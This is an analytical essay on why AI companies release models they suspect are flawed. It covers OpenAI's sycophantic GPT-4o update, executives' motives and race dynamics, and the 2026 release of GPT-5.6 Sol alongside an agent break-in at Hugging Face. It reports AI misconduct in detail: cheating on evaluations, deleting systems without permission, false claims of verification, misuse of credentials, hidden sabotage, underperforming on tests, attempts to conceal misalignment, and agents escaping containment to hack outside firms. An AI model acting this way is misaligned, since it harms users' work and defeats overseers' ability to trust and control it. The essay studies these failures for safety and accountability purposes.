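Dekker writes that the end of a sequence is often obvious, but in this case it is not. OpenAI's explanation ends with the return of an earlier version, GG, with "more balanced responses", which sounds like a quick recovery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. If the sequence instead ends in August, when the less flattering GPT-5 became the default, the release of HH is one episode in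 several months of trouble.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not attribute these cases to HH, which users had for only a few days. The cases are relevant to how OpenAI managed ChatGPT over the whole year, but counting them against the decision to release HH would mean judging that decision by harm it mostly did not cause.

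### What the update looked like before release

The third step is to establish what the people at OpenAI could see. The company updates a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

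A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If it counts for 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5. Neither signal has changed, so checking each one separately would not reveal the problem.

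Staff then ran "offline" tests on the finished update, using stored sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality, and safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, a step staff call a "vibe check". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

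The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users becoming emotionally dependent on a model, but their work was not yet part of the process. Staff tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

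### What the people deciding wanted, knew and attended to

OpenAI wanted the update to improve the model's personality and to get people to use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April, and four employees told them that users were more likely to return daily to HH. OpenAI includes "usage patterns" in its general description of A/B tests but does not mention that people returned to HH more often.

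OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update, despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". In that framing, release was the default, and anyone who wanted a delay had to justify it. A vague objection to the model's tone would have been hard to interpret because OpenAI intended the update to change the model's personality, so a different tone could have meant that it was working. OpenAI could also restore the old version in about a day, so a mistake may have seemed easy to undo.

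Dekker tells investigators to ask what had happened in similar circumstances before. OpenAI writes that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it has not disclosed how often testers felt uneasy about them or how the updates turned out. If testers had often objected to updates that went well, the people deciding had some reason to discount the objection to HH, as with the 27 memos that preceded harmless releases in the invented example. They had much less reason if such objections were rare.

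The company already knew about sycophancy in general. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included a rule against it. Some staff had also warned that training too heavily on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, according to a passage from the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reproduced by the blogger ziyunli. Engineers kept using those preferences because users liked the results. An investigator would want to know whether the people who approved HH had heard these warnings, and whether they thought of them when they looked at the A/B results.

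Warnings could also weaken before they reached the people who made product decisions. In March OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research showing that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers thought of prompting users to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, that some colleagues considered the study too small, and that the idea lapsed for months.

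### What "they ignored their testers" leaves out

OpenAI wrote that it had weighed the testers' impressions against the other results, made "the wrong call", and should have paid closer attention. Many people instead blamed the release on disregard for the testers, and FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) wrongly reported that OpenAI had admitted this. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

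Willison is probably right that the company would have done better to trust its testers. But saying what people could have done doesn't explain why the numbers convinced them so much more than the testers did. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly, and the A/B test measured whether users liked the model. If users enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on that test, so the good result was not an independent check on the training.

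A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose decision-makers initially see a 5 percent chance that an update is badly sycophantic, and that 90 percent of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60 percent of sound ones. A good A/B result then raises the chance of sycophancy to about 7 percent, even though it would look reassuring. If testers feel uneasy about 70 percent of sycophantic updates and 20 percent of sound ones, their unease raises the chance further, to about 22 percent. With other figures the unease might count for less, but a good A/B result cannot be evidence against sycophancy as long as flattery makes users like a model more.

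A company that tells its executives to respect testers but keeps judging updates by how much users like them will have the same argument between testers and user ratings at the next release. It also needs a test that a flattering model would fail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

Dekker's last step is to describe the events in general terms, so that people can recognize the pattern elsewhere. Here the pattern is a conflict between pleasing users and being honest with them, where the main check measured only one of those goals. The same pattern would appear if a company trained a coding model to pass automated tests and then approved it because it passed so many. Whether the pattern excuses the people who approved the release is a separate question.

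### The changes that followed

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems, including deception, hallucination and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try updates early, and explain each update's known limitations.

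The new tests address the gap in the evidence, and the blocking rule changes who has to justify what. Early trials by volunteers might also help, because volunteers can describe faults that a thumbs-up hides. Users identified the problem with HH within two days by complaining publicly.

Some evidence suggests that later models were better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that GPT-5 was less validating than its predecessor, and that psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's release process changed as promised. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

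The commercial pressure also came back. In October 2025 Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by year-end. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman later called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make HH sycophantic. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's "warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The same goals had favored HH, although user data can improve a model and a warm tone need not be sycophantic. A rule that lets testers block a release makes a difference only if managers apply it when usage figures favor going ahead.

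### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Much of this reconstruction depends on what OpenAI chose to publish. After a plane crash, investigators from outside the airline can usually read the flight recorders. But in this case, OpenAI both made the decision and holds the test results and internal messages, and it wrote the first account of the event.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but did not mention the testers or its decision to overrule them. It disclosed both days later, in a second explanation on May 2. The admissions in the second explanation are fairly credible because they damaged the company. A firm has little reason to claim falsely that it had no test for a fault its own guidelines prohibited, or that it went ahead after staff had expressed unease.

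The omissions in OpenAI's account call for more caution. OpenAI did not name the people who approved the release or publish the results that the update had to achieve. It discussed the system prompt only as part of the remedy, although Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law, said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted that message and found an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI also did not discuss its resources for testing, although Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from two weeks before the release that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. An investigator interested in the blunt end would want to know whether those cuts affected the review of HH.

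The most important disagreement is over whether testers had identified HH's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. If the people who approved HH had only a vague report that it felt off, it barely counted as a suspected-misaligned model. If they had read the channel, they knew what the suspected fault was and could have ordered a test for it.

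The employees' account is also uncertain, because some spoke anonymously and all spoke months after the update had failed in public, when hindsight may have made events seem clearer than they were. The dated Slack messages would resolve more questions than either account, since they would also show who had read the testers' concerns before the release.

Government lawyers may obtain these records. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records, including those on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In a separate lawsuit, Florida alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, according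 to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These are allegations, and they cover much more than the April update.

Lawsuits can bring out records that a company would not publish, but lawyers on each side look for the messages that help their case, which is the selective use of evidence Dekker warns about. Anyone who uses the filings to reconstruct the decision will need the whole Slack channel, including messages from days when nobody in it was worried.

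## Why would executives release a model they suspect is misaligned?

The people who approved HH may have heard only that it felt off. Executives who have read that a model deceived its testers or broke out of a test environment have a much stronger reason to stop, so a decision to release it needs more explanation. Two writers on AI safety tried to explain such decisions in advance. In 2026, executives and employees gave their own reasons, mostly in public arguments about how fast AI should develop.

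### Two earlier arguments

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asked why anyone would deploy a system that will seek power in ways its makers did not intend. Decision-makers may not know that the system is misaligned, because their tests are weak or because it behaves well during tests in order to get deployed. Their decision also depends on which costs and benefits they count. Profit, prestige, national power, progress against disease and the wish to beat competitors all favor deployment. Carlsmith points out that decision-makers may expect many of these benefits even from a misaligned system, since it can make money in the short term and they may hope to contain whatever goes wrong later.

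Carlsmith does not expect companies to sell systems that obviously misbehave, since few people would buy a cleaning robot that might kill the cat. Companies also have a lot to lose from a failure. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had direct costs of about 20 billion dollars. He worries more about systems that behave well whenever good behavior is useful, because he thinks these may be much easier to build than systems that are actually safe.

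In a 2024 blog post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research argued that even an escape attempt might not convince them. Colleagues could dismiss the attempt as a fluke, and the company's rivals would still be developing their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. It paused model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but released another model, GPT-6 Astra, within months.

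### What executives hope to gain

Revenue is the most obvious goal. In September 2026, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to go public, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and had been profitable for the past two quarters. But an executive gains little by giving revenue as the reason for a release. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions revenue in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes revenue the company has given up for its mission.

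Executives talk more readily about what AI can do for people. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who wants these cures would expect delay to cause deaths too. This argument is stronger against a long pause in development than against a few more weeks of tests on one model, because customers can keep using the previous model during the tests.

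A model that executives suspect is misaligned may also be the most useful one their company has. Suppose a coding model cheats on one task in a hundred and does the other 99 better than any competitor. Many customers would want it even if they knew about the cheating, and an executive could honestly say that withholding it would let them down.

Some executives also believe that a cautious company should stay among the few with the most capable models. Amodei calls his version of this the "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing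 the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the improvement in practices doesn't justify the added racing.

This belief makes it easier to approve a release. A company stays at the frontier partly by selling models, because sales help pay for training the next one. Like the driver with the warning light, an executive who sees revenue as a means to safety will therefore see release as serving both goals. Executives who think their company's success makes the world safer may feel no conflict, although that success doesn't make a particular model safe.

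In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published an essay arguing that the greatest danger is for one government or company to control AI. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. On this view, withholding a model does some harm because fewer people have access to powerful AI. Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day as the essay. That release is harder to reverse than OpenAI's release of HH, which OpenAI could replace in a day, because Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

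*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause, asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable. Zuckerberg's argument for spreading AI widely does not address Aguirre's concern. Wide release may limit any one owner's power, but it does nothing to stop a misaligned model from pursuing its own goals, and it gives the model more places to do so.

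### Ambiguous evidence and minor faults

Executives also differ over what an incident means. Amodei wrote in September that people could easily dismiss the OpenAI escape "because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal". But he feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. An executive who dismissed the incident could agree with Amodei about everything that had happened and still disagree about whether faults in the next, more capable model would do more harm, which the incident itself could not settle.

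Most known faults have been minor. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, describes coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. That is a serious nuisance, but few companies would withdraw a product over it. Amodei adds that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that refused to release any model with signs of misalignment might therefore release nothing, so executives have to decide how much misalignment to accept. Those who have approved several models with small faults may also fixate on that reassuring pattern when they get the next report.

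The evidence is also open to dispute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. One common kind of evidence is the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. The paper accepts that this text can suggest scheming but warns that it may reflect only part of the process that produces the model's answer. It also rejects the idea that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, since this can lead to groupthink.

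That is good advice about what to believe, but a decision to release a model also depends on how much harm it could do, as in the invented example of 100 releases. Executives who won't delay a release without proof that the model is scheming are applying a standard suited to scientific papers. Executives can accept every doubt raised in *Lessons from a Chimp* and still hold the model back.

Good test results may not be very reassuring either. *Scheming in the wild* mentions experiments in which some models did worse on a test when a high score would have made developers less likely to choose them for further development and release. Carlsmith had argued that as misaligned systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, they should make fewer of the mistakes that get them caught, unless testers improve as well. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the last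 one, its developers may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at hiding it. The results look the same either way, and an executive who wants to release the model has a strong incentive to prefer the first explanation.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its cyber capability would make it dangerous in the hands of attackers. The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes forgo general sales of a model it has already built, despite commercial and competitive pressure.

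But a dangerous capability is easier to act on than suspected misalignment. If a model can break into a well-defended computer, testers can show it doing so, and an outside expert can repeat the demonstration. Nobody needs to know what the model was trying to achieve. When people suspect misalignment, the model's aim is what they disagree about, and a colleague can nearly always propose a harmless explanation for what it did.

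The remedies differ too. Restricting access to a model directly reduces the danger from attackers and still lets trusted customers benefit from it. A misaligned model is itself part of the danger, because it could misbehave while a trusted customer was using it, perhaps with access to that customer's most valuable systems. Executives would then have to consider retraining the model or giving it up, and both cost more than restricting access. The Mythos decision is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic, or any other company, would do with a model that was no better than its rivals at hacking but had deceived its testers.

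### Rivals and China

The best evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure from rivals is that many of them asked for help with it. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

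Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Anthropic's and OpenAI's public responses to the letter. Anthropic supported it and said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more distant, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. Sam Altman had told a podcast, after the July escape, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". These statements concern the speed of the whole field, and supporting an option for later requires little of a company today. None of the signers was explaining why a particular model went on sale. Still, any of these companies could delay its own next release without asking anyone, and judging by the letter, many of their staff thought this would achieve too little.

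According to Fudan University's summary of a report on a possible pause, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore proposed that laboratories in several countries stop together, and only if each could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the related worry that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up.

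For American executives, many of those developers are in China. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper on competition with China that democracies must lead in AI "development and deployment", and Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Zuckerberg applies the argument to releases, writing that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk.

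The importance of a month's delay depends on the size of the lead. In a passage posted on LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A month's delay would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of a lead that size, if Chinese companies lost no time. Amodei called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" and went ahead with it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei and Zuckerberg both fear losing to authoritarian rivals, but they disagree about how much caution the lead allows.

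Fear of China is also a weaker reason to release a model than to build one, because a company that keeps its model in the laboratory still has it. Selling the model brings in money and users, but it also lets foreign competitors train weaker models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. A company that wants to preserve a lead over China therefore has a reason to delay general release, at least until it can make copying harder.

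### The race in numbers

Competition can persuade even an executive who cares about everyone's safety to release a risky model. In an invented example, a company has a model that carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. If the company holds it back, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will ship an equally risky model. If the company releases it, the rival stays out of the market. Holding back leaves a risk of 0.9 × 2 percent, or 1.8 percent, so releasing adds only 0.2 percentage points.

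Suppose that a catastrophe would do 100 billion dollars of harm and that the model would bring the world 500 million dollars of benefit. The company's release adds 200 million dollars to the expected harm, which is less than the benefit, so releasing seems worthwhile. But its rival and every other company with a similar model can make the same calculation. Once one of them releases, the world bears the full 2 percent risk, an expected harm of 2 billion dollars for 500 million in benefit. The risk would have been zero if they had all held back. Each company correctly expects its rivals to release, since they all reason as it does.

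Carlsmith's explanation of this kind of failure relies partly on selfishness. Like the owner of a coal plant, an AI company may not bear most of the damage it risks. But in the example, the company counts the harm to everyone and still releases the model, so better motives alone would not solve the problem. The companies need some way to hold back together.

The figure of 0.2 points depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

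| Assumption | Risk if the company releases | Risk if it holds back | Added by releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival ships only if the company holds back | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| The rival ships with 90% probability either way, and the two risks are independent | 3.8% | 1.8% | 2.0 points |
| The company's restraint lowers the rival's chance of shipping to 60% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 points |
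| The rival's model is twice as risky | 2.0% | 3.6% | −1.6 points |

The second row is closer to the real market, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sell models at once. If the company's model can cause a catastrophe that the rival's would not have caused, the rival's release hardly reduces the risk the company adds. "Someone else would have done it" describes the risk well only where one release replaces another.

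The last row is the case for a cautious company at the frontier. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, makes a version of it for Anthropic. If the company thinks that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when it moves quickly, but only 60 percent when others do, then it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. This reasoning holds if the company really is safer. But two rivals may each believe that the other's model is twice as risky. At least one of them must be wrong, yet each would release its model believing it was making the world safer.

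Real competition does not have to lead to a race to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain from being first but sometimes avoid such a race, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market stop them. Anything that lowers the rival's 90 percent also raises the share of the risk that a company has to attribute to its own decision, as in the third row.

### Stated reasons and actual motives

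The local rationality principle is about the goals people actually had. A chief executive's essay is evidence of the reasons the executive wants the public to consider, and customers, regulators and investors will read it.

Critics have noticed that these reasons fit each company's position well. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Meta has struggled to keep up, and Zuckerberg opposes delay, wants to share models openly, and defends distillation, which would help a company that is behind learn from those ahead. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, although he agrees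 with Zuckerberg that open models matter.

Lane's view shows why self-interest proves little about an executive's sincerity. People with nothing to gain also hold these opinions, and both sincere and cynical executives would argue for a policy that suits their company. Executives may also have chosen their companies' strategies because of what they already believed. Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI years before he helped found Anthropic.

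Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks from November. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to any incident (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei could not have been sure of the rise in advance, but investors do not seem to have treated the measures as a sacrifice.

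Outsiders cannot easily check even how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

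Outsiders can find out what a company released and when, what its system card disclosed, and what its executives said in public. They can also look for cases where a stated reason conflicts with the company's interest. If an executive says that fear of China justified a quick release, outsiders can check whether the company also moved quickly when no Chinese model was close. They usually cannot see which reasons carried weight in the meeting where executives approved a particular model. Executives may also misremember those reasons, as people in Fischhoff's studies misremembered their own predictions.

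Some people may soon be better able to learn executives' reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. Evaluators who read internal memos before a release could compare the reasons in them with those the company later gives in public. The public would learn the result only if the company let the evaluators publish it.

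## What was known when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI left a fairly full public record of what it and its outside testers had found before it released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It released Sol, which had cheated repeatedly in tests, to a limited group of users on June 26 and to the public on July 9. Astra followed on September 3. In July, OpenAI models being tested internally with safeguards removed broke into outside systems. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed this on July 16. Anyone who now judges the decision to release Sol knows about the break-in, unlike the people who made the decision.

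Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know at first who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In August, OpenAI published a longer investigation, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The table combines these accounts and adds when the public learned of each event.

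| Date (2026) | Event | Public from |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in testing reach the internet without permission. | August |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews Sol, and the evaluator METR publishes its findings. | June 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents. On-call staff let the test continue. | August |
| July 8–13 | The main part of the break-in takes place. | July 16 |
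| July 9 | OpenAI releases Sol to the public. | July 9 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible. | July 21 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra. | September 3 |

### What OpenAI disclosed about Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol had a greater tendency than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what users intended, although the absolute rates remained low. To measure this, OpenAI took records of its staff's coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had both models continue from the same point. A third model simulated the files and tools that the agent would have used, and a monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

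Level 3 meant an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI gave examples. A user told Sol to delete three remote machines. It could not find them, so it cleared three others without asking and later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work. In another session it wrote that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not. In a third it found and copied login credentials that the user had not authorized it to use. Level 4 meant an action that was part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol take one.

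The most frequent category in OpenAI's chart was getting around restrictions, at about 0.25 percent, or 1 task in 400. At that rate, an engineer who gives Sol 20 tasks a day would see one such action about every 20 working days, and a company with 1,000 such engineers would see about 50 a day. Customers might see fewer, because OpenAI's staff often ran Sol at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspected made the problem worse. OpenAI cautioned that the simulation did not directly measure safety for outside users and advised them to supervise Sol's work on long coding tasks.

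OpenAI reported that Sol also scored lower than GPT-5.5, 0.83 to 0.88, on a test of whether a model avoids overwriting a user's changes. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, however, the company's simulation predicted that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5.

Outside testers also gave OpenAI mixed evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted. When AISI placed Sol in the middle of ongoing sabotage, the model continued it about 1 percent of the time, and in 76 percent of those cases it hid this from the user. Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of AISI's hacking tests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found no sign that Sol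 was substantially more dangerous than earlier models.

The card is also evidence of what OpenAI was paying attention to. Of the six things the company listed as most important to know about the release, five concerned safeguards against misuse or the benefits of broad access. The other discussed whether Sol could carry out cyberattacks and mentioned misalignment only in its last sentence. OpenAI was mainly worried that people might use Sol to do harm, and it had tested its safeguards against that more intensively than for any earlier model. A team focused on attackers could reasonably see a model that was too eager to finish its tasks as a lesser problem.

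### METR's evaluation

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR could not produce a reliable figure for Sol because the model cheated so much. It counted exploiting a bug in the test setup or using a method that the task prohibited as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

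METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The estimate of Sol's time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

- If it counted them as failures, the horizon was about 11.3 hours.
- If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours.
- If it discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400.

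METR did not consider any of these figures robust and relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. OpenAI summarized these findings in its system card and suggested that the cheating came from training the model to follow instructions and persist with a task.

METR also argued that the misbehavior was reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing its conduct and had told METR about it. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to be aligned. It credited several of the company's practices, including monitoring how staff used models internally. OpenAI had also refrained from penalizing what a model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Such penalties can teach a model to conceal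 its intentions.

This inference is partly sound. A model that cheats clumsily probably can't yet hide a complicated plan, so Sol's open cheating is some evidence that Sol couldn't. It is weaker evidence about how well the monitoring works, because catching many clumsy attempts reveals little about how many subtle ones it missed.

METR itself limited this argument. It wrote that it might become more concerned if future models displayed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had grounds for this concern, since OpenAI had reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR had seen Sol reason a good deal about how testers were evaluating it. METR added that the usual pre-release tests cannot settle whether a model has learned to hide its faults, because answering that question requires deep access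 to the company's internal systems.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. It asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two early warnings

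On July 9, the people who approved Sol could have known that it cheated and sometimes hid it, and that several outside testers had looked for worse behavior without finding any. Its predecessor, already on sale, had similar faults, and rivals were also selling strong models. Given this, the release made sense as a choice to accept a known nuisance.

OpenAI as a company knew more than that. Some of its staff had seen agents in testing reach the internet without permission in May, and others had received the alert of June 27. Axios and Forlini do not report why the on-call staff let the test continue, or whether anyone who approved Sol had heard about either warning. An investigator following Dekker's method would ask how many similar alerts the staff received in a normal week, what the June 27 alert displayed, and whether they had the authority to stop an evaluation. An alert that stands out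 in August may have been one of dozens in June, like the testers' memos in the invented example of 100 releases.

Outside investigators did not examine this period. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13 for their 91-page analysis of the incident, so what the public knows about the May and June warnings depends on OpenAI. Before the analysis appeared, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, which may eventually show who knew what.

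Some of the causes arose before the on-call staff were involved. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes been rewarded during training for exploiting their environment when their normal tools did not work. It also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Both conditions came from choices that people at the blunt end made when they designed the training and set the tests.

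In the weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Because three leading companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, the explanation probably includes something they share, such as test environments built for weaker models. That makes it less likely that one careless team caused the problem, but the standard all three companies followed may still have been too low.

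### What the incident implies for the release of Sol

The incident happened in internal testing, so it does not by itself show that OpenAI was wrong to release Sol to the public. The models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and they had been instructed to develop attacks as part of the test. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol took part, but a research prototype that the company had never intended to release was mainly responsible. In September the company wrote, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incident. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, but they would plausibly have at least made the break-in much harder.

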